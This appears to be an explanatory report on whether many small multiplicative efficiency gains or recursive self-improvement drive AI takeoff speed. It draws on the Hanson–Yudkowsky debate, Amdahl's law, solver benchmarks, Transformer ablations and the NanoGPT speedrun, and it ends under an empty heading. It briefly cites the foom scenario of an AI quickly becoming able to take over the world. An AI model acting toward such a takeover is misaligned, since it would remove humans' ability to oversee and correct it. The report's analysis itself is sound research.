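# Many small AI improvements compared with recursive self-improvement: how each adds up and what it means for takeoff speed

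## The two kinds of improvement being compared

AI systems get better through many modest improvements, such as a training method that wastes less computing power, a cleaner set of training texts, or a better way of splitting work across chips. Each may be worth a factor of about 1.2, and because the factors multiply, many of them together can produce an enormous change. Recursive self-improvement adds a feedback loop in which better AI helps find the next improvements sooner. Both affect the speed of a possible AI takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how much each would contribute.

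Two hypothetical laboratories start with the same model, and each improvement either of them finds makes training 1.2 times as efficient. In the first laboratory, the staff find one improvement a month, however capable the model becomes. Efficiency rises about 9-fold after one year, 80-fold after two and 700-fold after three. This growth is exponential because efficiency rises by the same percentage every month, and it happens without any help from the model.

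In the second laboratory, each improvement also shortens the wait for the next one. If the first takes a month and each later wait is 5% shorter than the one before, this laboratory has 17 improvements after a year instead of 12, and efficiency has risen 22-fold. After a year and a half it has 44 improvements and a 3,000-fold rise, compared with 27-fold in the first laboratory. If the waits kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many improvements would arrive within the first 20 months, so in any real laboratory something would have to stop the waits from shrinking.

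But the second laboratory may not accelerate. Suppose each good idea takes about 5% more work to find than the last. The extra work then cancels the AI's help, improvements arrive once a month, and growth is exponential, just as in the first laboratory. If ideas get harder to find faster than that, growth is slower than exponential, even with the feedback loop.

### Measuring progress

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform while training a model. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. An improvement that has the same effect as 1.2 times the computing power is a compute multiplier of 1.2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles its training compute and makes four improvements of 1.2 therefore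 has about 4.1 times as much effective compute as before (2 × 1.2⁴).

Efficiency is convenient to track, but it is different from ability. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that models built on efficiency avoid the very hard problem of measuring intelligence. But when efficiency rises rapidly in such a model, the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour and leaves out any gain in how clever the AI is. One common measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score.

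Charts of efficiency and compute usually have a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same factor, such as ten. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a chart, and growth whose percentage rate keeps rising appears as a line that bends upward. An upward bend is weak evidence of feedback, because the first laboratory could produce one by hiring more people every month. Self-sustaining acceleration means growth in AI capability that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips, so the term excludes acceleration that depends on hiring.

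### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean different things, which two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI models, sorted out in a July 2026 note. All of these uses refer to feedback from what models can do to how models improve. For some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, any such feedback counts. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous growth. Two writers can therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun at a company and both be right under their own definitions.

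An older usage of "recursive" depends on the kind of system involved. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed several types of self-improving software and counted a system as recursive only if it gets better at improving itself.

The METR researchers dropped RSI as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is. Ord defines it very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains fizzle out or explode. This report uses the broad sense, in which RSI is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more, whether the feedback is weak or strong. A narrow definition would partly settle the comparison in advance, because a process that must be explosive to count as RSI will obviously dominate a takeoff. Weak feedback can also matter a great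 deal. Ord gives the example of AI that makes the whole human-only trajectory run ten times as fast without changing its shape.

Some critics doubt that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to anything definite. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that a loop needs varied inputs to amplify anything, and that today's AI agents tend to converge on the same ideas because they are many copies of one trained model. This is a serious objection to the idea of a laboratory running without people, but a weaker one to the broad sense of RSI, in which the whole enterprise of staff, models and chips improves. In that sense, a weak loop already exists when an engineer finishes the next model sooner because the current one wrote some of the code.

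### Where the question comes from

The argument that self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

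As Ord observes, Good assumed that the step can be repeated, with the first AI building a second, the second a third and so on. But repetition alone is not enough for an explosion. If successive machines brought gains of 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, halving each time, every machine would be better than its designer, yet the total gain would never reach a factor of 1.5. Good also gave no reason to think that the tenth machine would follow the ninth any sooner than the second followed the first.

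The name came later, and Ord cites *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for it. That work is about designing benevolent AI and has a section on "seed AI", an AI built to improve itself. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, which they later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities.

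Hanson observed that tools have always helped make better tools. People use one type of tool to improve another, and these chains often form loops, which contribute to ordinary economic growth. Now and then a set of tools improves together unusually fast, but such bursts usually end quickly. Hanson counted at most three in all of history that had produced a large, lasting change in the growth rate of the world economy. He therefore asked why we should expect a small team with self-improving tools to overtake everyone else.

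Hanson used Douglas Engelbart's work as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools, and by 1968 the team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The project looked like an ideal candidate for runaway improvement, but Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that it came nowhere near displacing much, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explained that a tool needs a few key insights and also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The case shows that a real self-improvement loop can be far too weak to run away even in skilled hands, though it doesn't rule out that another loop could.

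Yudkowsky's reply separated ordinary accumulation from recursion. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes a cascade as one thing leading to another while the search itself goes no faster. For example, farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, a process's output feeds back into its input in a way that can repeat. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. Just below a critical number of neutrons per split, the reaction levelled off, and just above it, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy is loose, because nobody can apply the same software improvement twice and each new one needs a new idea.

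A second post, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), illustrates the distinction with two investors. The first earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the payments. Total earnings then rise by $100,500 a year, which is still a straight line. The second puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the payments, so the holding compounds at 4% a year. The first case follows dy/dt = A and the second follows dy/dt = Ay, where y is the sum so far and A is a constant. Yudkowsky put Engelbart closer to the first investor, because his team's inventions helped only a little with further inventing. A compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) that optimises its own code also resembles the first investor, since it speeds itself up once and then stops improving.

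Hanson answered in the comments that "recursive" could mean growth that accelerates or a loop of factors that each encourage the next, and that many such loops don't accelerate growth. The METR researchers ran into much the same ambiguity eighteen years later. Yudkowsky granted that closing a loop can leave growth slower than before if the returns to further work diminish.

They disagreed most about how sudden and how concentrated the result would be. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with various people inventing technologies over decades and building on each other's inventions. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* describes the opposing view that a cheap, unnoticed AI in a basement could, within, say, a weekend, become able to take over the world.

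### A question that evidence could answer

The growth record alone cannot show which process is at work. *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates this with Moore's law, which Yudkowsky used in the version that says computers double in speed every eighteen months. The record fits two hypotheses equally well, because human researchers have always thought at the same rate. One is that computer speed doubles every eighteen calendar months, and the other is that it doubles with every eighteen months of thinking and experimenting by researchers. The hypotheses make different predictions only if someone changes how fast the researchers think and work.

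Yudkowsky therefore imagined limiting engineers at the chip maker Intel to computers from 1998, which were ten years old at the time, and asked how much later the next generation of chips would arrive. As an outsider to the industry, he guessed that the doubling time would change by about a month, which would make the feedback loop through Intel's own computers weak. A commenter objected that engineers cannot design modern chips without heavy simulation on modern machines, and Yudkowsky conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real obstacle.

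Yudkowsky then imagined researchers who are software running on the chips they design. If they were given chips from six doublings ahead, their progress would be 64 times as fast in calendar time. Without those chips, the first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and so on until they reached some physical limit. He did not think this scenario realistic, but used it to show how much more researchers gain from running on their own product than from merely using it.

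The same intervention can be applied to the two imaginary laboratories. A 1,000-fold rise in efficiency takes 38 successive 1.2-fold improvements. The second laboratory gets there in about 17 months because its wait for each improvement is 5% shorter than the last. If its researchers had to keep working with the original model while the models they built went on improving, they would need 38 months. If ideas also get harder at just the rate that cancels the help from better models, the laboratory needs 38 months with the feedback loop in place, and its chart is the same straight line as the first laboratory's. Without the loop, it would need about 114 months. Feedback can therefore account for most of the speed of a process that shows no acceleration. For real AI development, the question is how much slower takeoff would be if every improvement still arrived but none of them sped up research.

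## How multiplicative gains combine, and when they do not

Both imaginary laboratories needed 38 improvements for a 1,000-fold gain because each improvement multiplied the effect of all the earlier ones. Real improvements often combine this way, but some combine much less well, and multiplying those anyway can make the estimated gain hundreds of times too large.

### The product rule

If one change makes training 1.5 times as efficient, another makes it 1.2 times as efficient, and neither alters the effect of the other, the two together make it 1.8 times as efficient. In general, n improvements of size m multiply efficiency by mⁿ. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

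log(total gain) = n × log(m)

The number of improvements needed to reach a target is the logarithm of the target divided by the logarithm of m, the factor each improvement multiplies by. A 1,000-fold gain takes 10 improvements of 2x, 38 of 1.2x, 142 of 1.05x or 695 of 1.01x. A laboratory can do without breakthroughs if it finds small improvements fast enough, since about seventy gains of 1% equal one doubling. But errors in estimating each improvement also compound. If a laboratory estimates each improvement at 1.2x and the true figure is 1.15x, 38 of them give about a 200-fold gain instead of 1,000-fold.

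Now suppose that k improvements of size m arrive every year. After t years efficiency has risen by a factor of m to the power kt. This is exponential growth, and the doubling time is constant:

doubling time in years = log(2) / (k × log(m))

Six improvements a year that each multiply efficiency by 1.2 raise it about 3-fold a year (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99). At that rate, efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months and grows 1,000-fold in a little over six years. With three such improvements a year, it grows about 1.7-fold a year.

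The rule that gains multiply works best when the quantity being reduced is a product of several factors. For example, training time equals the number of training steps, times the calculations in each step, times the time per calculation. If one engineer halves the number of steps and another halves the time per calculation, training takes a quarter as long.

### Costs that add

Many jobs consist of stages that run one after another, so their times add and speedups to different stages do not multiply. Suppose a job has ten stages that each take a tenth of the total time. Doubling the speed of one stage saves a twentieth of the total, which makes the whole job 1.05 times as fast. Doubling the speed of all ten makes the job 2 times as fast, not the 1,024 times that multiplying ten factors of 2 would give. Even making one stage instantaneous makes the job only 1.11 times as fast, because the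 other nine stages still take nine tenths of the original time.

The general formula follows from the same bookkeeping. Set the original time to 1, let p be the share of it that engineers speed up, and let s be the factor by which they speed it up. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the improved share now takes p/s, so

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, limits the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If the part that took a fraction p of the original time runs s times as fast, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − p) as s grows and never passes it. For example, if engineers make nine tenths of a job 10 times as fast, the whole job runs 5.3 times as fast. Making that part 100 times as fast raises the overall speedup to 9.2, and the limit is 10. The law also applies when AI speeds up only some of the tasks that make up research.

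Multiplying the gains still gives the right total if engineers time the whole job after each change, keeping all the earlier changes in place. In the ten-stage job, the first doubling gives 1.053, the second 1.056 and the tenth 1.1, and the product of all ten is exactly 2. If they instead test each change alone against the original job, they get 1.053 every time, and the product is only 1.67. So multiplying gains measured separately can understate the total as well as overstate it.

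Amdahl's law has an equivalent for efficiency. Because algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute a developer needs, two necessary processes whose compute costs add have an overall efficiency A given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to explain why AI progress might come in spurts. Suppose both parts start at 2, so that A is 1, and AI can improve only the second part. A tenfold gain there raises A to 1.8, and a further hundredfold gain raises it almost to its limit of 2. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂, meaning the percentage rise in A when A₂ rises by 1%, is A₁/(A₁ + A₂). It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 after the tenfold gain. As it falls, a feedback loop that depends on improving the second part weakens, and progress stalls unless AI also speeds up work on the first part.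 Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI will help most where people can check results easily, as when they make a finished model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures.

### Overlap, ceilings, scale and selection

When two improvements remove the same waste, their gains do not multiply. Suppose a sixth of a training run's compute goes on repeated text, and a laboratory has two tools that each find and delete the repeats. Either tool alone makes training 1.2 times as efficient. Using both still gives 1.2, not the 1.44 that multiplying their gains would give. Testing each tool by removing it from the finished system is also misleading, since each looks worthless when the other still deletes the repeats.

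This happens in solvers, which are programs that find the best plan under a set of limits, such as the best delivery schedule for a given fleet. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) studied them in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. When a developer switches off one component, the remaining components often supply part of its effect. Components can also add to each other's effects, because when one simplifies a problem, another can sometimes simplify it further. Koch and colleagues therefore saw no easy and meaningful way to say how much each feature had contributed to two decades of progress.

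Some improvements have a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out one kind of operation on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of what the chip can do, its efficiency can at most double. That leaves room for three improvements by a factor of 1.2 and part of a fourth, however many engineers or AI systems work on it.

The gain from an improvement can also depend on the size of the job. Suppose a job needs ten hours of preparation and then one hour for each batch of data. Eliminating the preparation makes a ten-batch job twice as fast but a thousand-batch job only 1.01 times as fast. The preparation is a smaller share of the larger job, so by Amdahl's law removing it helps less. An AI laboratory that tests ideas on small models because they cost less can easily adopt changes that do little for its largest models. Gains can also increase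 with scale, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of faster efficiency gains at the frontier than at small scale.

Some measured gains are only measurement error. Suppose a team tests 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and its measurement error has a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the best of the 100 will look like a gain of about 12.5%. If the team adopts the winner each time, after ten such rounds the recorded gains will multiply to about 3.2-fold, though nothing has improved. If some of the changes do work, part of the winner's apparent gain is real, but the team will still tend to overestimate it. Retesting each winner in a fresh trial removes the bias.

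An error of 5% is small compared with the usual variation in computer timing. Koch and colleagues found that running times on their test machine commonly varied by 25% or more, partly because modern processors change their clock speed with load. They also note that developers had spent years tuning solvers to the public test problems, which favours the newer versions and may exaggerate progress. Training an AI system towards a well-known benchmark may exaggerate progress in the same way.

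### A chain of gains in matrix multiplication

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) examines ways to keep computing fast once transistors stop shrinking. Its best-known example multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Rewriting a four-line Python program in C made it 47 times as fast, according to Mytton's *Paper notes*, and further work brought the total speedup to a factor of 62,806. Python Programming Learning Circle's *Beyond Moore's Law* splits the 47-fold speedup into a factor of 10.8 from Python to Java and 4.4 from Java to C, and gives the final running time as 0.41 seconds, down from about seven hours.

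Tao Schardl, who co-wrote the article, presented every step of a separate run of the same task in the MIT lecture *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023).

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Factor for this step | Factor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops reordered to use memory better | 177.68 | 6.5 | 118 |
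| Compiler's optimisations turned on | 54.63 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Loops spread over many processor cores | 3.04 | 18.0 | 6,921 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Compiler uses instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Programmer chooses those instructions by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

(The slide prints 1.4 for the division into blocks, but the running times give 2.3.)

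The product rule works here for two reasons. First, every version performs the same multiplications and additions, about 137 billion in all, and each change lowers the average time per operation, so it speeds up nearly the whole job. Second, Schardl timed each version with all the earlier changes in place. Even so, the same change can give different factors in different tests. Moving from Java to C gave a factor of 4.4 in the 2020 article and 2.1 in the lecture, although the total speedups differ by less than 20%.

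The last version in the table reaches 41.7% of the machine's theoretical peak speed, so this way of multiplying matrices could speed up by at most another factor of 2.4 on that machine. That leaves room for only one more 1.8-fold speedup.

Schardl then moved to a newer machine with 48 cores and a theoretical peak about 5.4 times as high. The program that divides the matrices into blocks ran only 1.2 times as fast there, while the version with hand-chosen instructions ran more than 3 times as fast. Because the better software gained much more from the better hardware, the combined speedup can't be found by multiplying a single "hardware factor" by a "software factor". The compiler's own use of instructions that process several numbers at once gave a 1.9-fold speedup on the old machine but only a 1.2-fold speedup on the new one.

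One of Schardl's rewrites shows how a bottleneck can cancel an improvement. It halved the number of reads from the processor's fastest memory, yet the program slowed from 0.052 to 0.063 seconds. The new method had to rearrange numbers inside the processor, and that work needed the same circuits as the arithmetic. Schardl's fastest program was faster than Intel's professional library on 48 cores (0.052 seconds versus 0.061) but slower on 24 cores (0.092 versus 0.082).

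Leiserson and colleagues predicted in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* that future improvements from software, algorithms and hardware design would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and would meet diminishing returns.

### Three decades of optimisation software

Solvers have a longer record. A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums, such as finding the cheapest mix of foods that meets a set of dietary requirements. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must also be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder.

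*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) found that better algorithms made one linear-programming solver, CPLEX, about 3,300 times as fast between 1988 and 2004. Computers became about 1,600 times as fast over the same period, and Bixby multiplied the two factors to get 5,280,000. Schardl's results are a reason for some caution about that multiplication, but a test on one problem with about 400,000 constraints confirms that the software gain alone can be very large. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports that the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve the problem, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59 seconds, all on the same type of computer. The 2003 version was therefore 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version, a factor calculated without multiplying separate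 results.

For mixed-integer problems, Bixby did have to multiply the speedups between versions. In late 2007 he ran the twelve CPLEX versions released since 1991 on 1,892 real problems, using identical machines and stopping any run that reached 30,000 seconds. He compared each version with the one before and averaged the ratios of their solution times using a geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply. Version 2.1 was about 3.1 times as fast as version 1.2, version 3.0 nearly 5.5 times as fast as 2.1, and version 6.5 more than 10 times as fast as 6.0. These three speedups multiply to about 170, and the remaining ones also multiply to roughly 170. The product of all the speedups was more than 29,000.

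Progress was uneven. The tenfold jump in 1998 came when the developers set out to add as many as they could of the ideas that researchers had published over the previous thirty years, which commercial solvers had almost entirely ignored. Bixby reported essentially no improvement in the standard linear programming algorithms after 2004. Those algorithms had improved by a factor of thousands over the previous twenty years, although most people in the field had thought at the start of that period that they were already as good as they would get.

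Bixby extended the mixed-integer chain with six releases of another solver, Gurobi, which gained factors of 2.4, 2.2, 1.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.4. He puts their combined gain at 38.6, and that of the whole chain since 1991 at over 1.1 million, or 1.8-fold a year. Even his own figures differ somewhat, with a factor of 16.2 for Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 in his 2012 article and 12.8 in his 2015 slides.

According to Koch and colleagues, the optimisation researcher Andrea Lodi compared the oldest and newest CPLEX versions directly, running version 1.2 against version 11.0 on 1,734 mixed-integer problems, and found an average speedup of 67.9 times. Bixby's chain, which covers the same two versions, gives a speedup more than 400 times as large.

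Much of the gap comes from the time limit. If the old version is stopped after 30,000 seconds and the new one finishes in 100, the test records a 300-fold speedup, even if the old version would have needed years. Version 1.2 solved only 15% of the problems in time, so the limit affected most of Lodi's comparisons, and 67.9 is certainly too low. The limit affects Bixby's chain less, because neighbouring versions are closer in speed. But each link uses only the problems that at least one of its two versions could solve, so later links include harder problems, and newer solvers tend to gain most on hard problems. In one earlier study of CPLEX, the average speedup was about 12, but it was 528 on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Bixby's figure of 29,000, which he called "projected", therefore doesn't describe the speedup on any fixed set of problems, and it may be well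 above the speedup on a typical problem.

Koch and colleagues' own comparison covers about 2001 to 2020. Using the fastest solver available for each problem at each date, they found that algorithms had become about 9 times as fast for linear problems and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer ones. The mixed-integer gain is roughly 1.2-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold in Bixby's chain. The two estimates cover different periods, and they also differ in how they treat problems that the old software couldn't solve. Koch and colleagues counted those separately, including 149 that no old solver finished within 24 hours, and they say that their averages considerably underestimate progress as a result.

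AI researchers face the same difficulty when they combine efficiency gains. The cleanest test would be to train a model with the oldest methods until it matched the newest model, and count the extra compute. For a large gain, that run would take too much compute to be practical, just as the 1991 solver would take years to finish. Researchers then have to multiply the results of shorter comparisons, and the total depends heavily on the tasks and scales they chose for each one.

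## How large individual improvements to AI have been

AI companies rarely publish the sizes of the improvements they find. The best-known account from inside the industry is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, frequently small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes ones of about 2x, and very occasionally ones of about 10x. Amodei can see internal results, but his figures are round and he doesn't say how many of each size a company finds.

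How much each size of improvement contributes to progress depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose a laboratory finds twenty improvements of 1.2x, three of 2x and one of 10x. The small ones multiply to about 38x and the 2x ones to 8x, so the total is about 3,070x. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives the small improvements 45% of the total, the 2x improvements 26% and the 10x improvement 29%. With only ten small improvements, their share would be 29%, and with forty it would be 62%.

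DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to the best American models on some tasks and cost much less to train. Amodei argued that an ordinary accumulation of improvements explained this result, which many people took for a breakthrough. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind American models from the year before. Together, these estimates imply that a training cost about eight times lower than that of the American models would have been on trend. This is weak evidence about DeepSeek, because the fourfold rate is a guess and Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, but it shows how a year of ordinary gains can look like a breakthrough to outsiders.

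### Taking a modern model apart

Researchers outside the companies can measure published improvements by removing them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on hundreds of language models, that efficiency had risen about 22,000-fold over that period.

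In one set of experiments, researchers took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss (how badly a model predicts the next piece of text). The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, to an earlier point in each layer. A modern optimiser, the rule that adjusts the model after each batch of text, gave 1.67x over a much older one. A better way of encoding word order gave 1.44x, and a new activation function gave 1.17x. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, made a difference of less than 5%.

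The combined gain from these changes was smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together, the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one, although multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. An old component can likewise perform worse among new ones, which makes its replacement look more valuable than it was. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because another interpretation of the same experiments gives 2.7 instead of 1.33.

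The large gains came from elsewhere. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one step at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. If C is training compute and excess loss is the loss above the minimum that any model could reach, the curves are

Transformer: excess loss = a × C^(−0.093)

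LSTM: excess loss = b × C^(−0.067)

where a and b are constants. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs rises as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of the two, therefore grows as compute to the power 0.39. Each time a developer spends ten times as much compute on a Transformer, its advantage over an LSTM becomes about 2.4 times as large. In the experiments the advantage grew from 7.9x at a high loss to 29x at a lower one. Extended to the training budgets of 2017, it was about 77x.

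The second large gain comes from dividing compute better between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used the formulas in the two studies to calculate that this correction gave a 3.7x gain at 2023 compute budgets. They did not measure the gain directly, and they assumed that developers had followed the 2020 advice.

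Their reconstruction for 2023 multiplies three gains: 352x from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6x from all the changes whose benefit does not depend on scale. The 2.6x includes a factor of 2, taken from other studies, for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The total gain is about 3,360x, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. With a small budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the same inventions give only about 20x.

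The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5, equivalent to only about ten improvements of 1.2x each. Better training data or many small, unpublished improvements could account for the gap. If small improvements accounted for all of it, their share of the total gain, measured on a log scale, would be 28% instead of 12%.

The total is very uncertain. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 2023 figure extrapolates their results to roughly 100,000 times as much compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% either way gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs, which few people have studied at scale. The two large changes still supply most of the total when the gap varies by 25%,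 so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the size of the total.

### When an old idea keeps paying

Some improvements yield larger gains at larger training scales, which complicates any count of improvements. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM rose every year without any further invention. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers.

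Some of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore be the growing return on one discovery from 2017. This matters for takeoff, because an AI that sped up research would not by itself speed up the building of data centres. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = T × min(A, T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that a scale-dependent improvement may look modest in a cheap test, so researchers may need large budgets even to notice it.

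But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more optimistic reading, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large compute budgets because budgets kept growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed size, and past results don't show how many they would find.

### A public record of small gains

The most detailed public record of small improvements is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting time was 45 minutes, set by Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Entrants may change almost anything except the training text, and those who set a new record must publish their code.

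Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the contest's own list of its first 21 records, which brought the time down to 2.93 minutes by January 2025. No step reached 1.5x. These were the five largest:

| Record | Main change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, better encoding of word order | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | New optimiser, Muon | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
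| 5 | Four changes to the network and its starting values | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, other adjustments | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster method for handling long texts | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |

These five steps multiply to 5.0x and the other fifteen to 3.1x, so even here a few improvements account for more than half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Some records bundle several changes, so the individual improvements were smaller than the table shows.

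Progress then continued in much smaller steps. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, helped by many techniques not yet published outside the contest. METR (2026) counted 82 records by April 2026 and a total speedup of 33x, an average of 4.4% a step. From record 19 onwards, entrants cut the time by 57% over 63 steps, an average of about 1.3% each, and no single contribution cut it by more than 8%. In June 2026, according to Wang (2026), work that used AI to improve AI lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which makes the total speedup about 35-fold.

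How original an idea was had little to do with how much time it saved. In an April analysis, METR (2026) rated how non-obvious the idea behind each of the first 77 records was. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave 21x of the 31x speedup up to that point, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. Muon's first record was a 1.26x gain, smaller than the 1.43x gain of record 12, which came largely from adopting a software library that others had written. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, made with help from an AI model.

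A weakness of the contest record is that it counts only the effort of plugging in that library, which its developers may have worked on for a long time. Ideas imported from elsewhere gave 6.7x of the speedup, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0x, and ideas that began in the contest gave 1.6x. The July study estimated that an original change took about eight times as much work for each 1% gain as a copied one.

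Most of the work went into ideas that failed. Based on interviews with two leading entrants and an AI model's estimates, METR put the labour needed for a 1% gain since record 19 at about 16 hours. This figure stayed roughly level while training speed doubled, which is surprising because researchers usually expect ideas to get harder to find. For example, Cotra (2026) assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that each new compute multiplier takes more work to discover than the last. The entrants said that good ideas were running short, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. METR doubts that the labour needed would stay level over a wider range, and its estimates of hours are rough.

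Some of the gains also shrink on larger models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, concedes that some methods probably won't scale. A test in October 2024 applied the methods found so far to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the contest's usual size. That model matched the largest GPT-2 on a standard test and was 2.5 times cheaper to train than Karpathy's version. At the time, the small model was training about 3.5 times as fast as at the start of the contest. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* likewise found slightly larger gains on small models, and found no speedrun technique that clearly becomes more valuable with scale, as the Transformer does.

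Gundlach estimates that using chips more fully accounts for a factor of only about 1.1 in the speedrun, because Karpathy's starting program already used the hardware well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts such gains in a separate class because they always have a ceiling.

### From GPT-2 to a yearly rate

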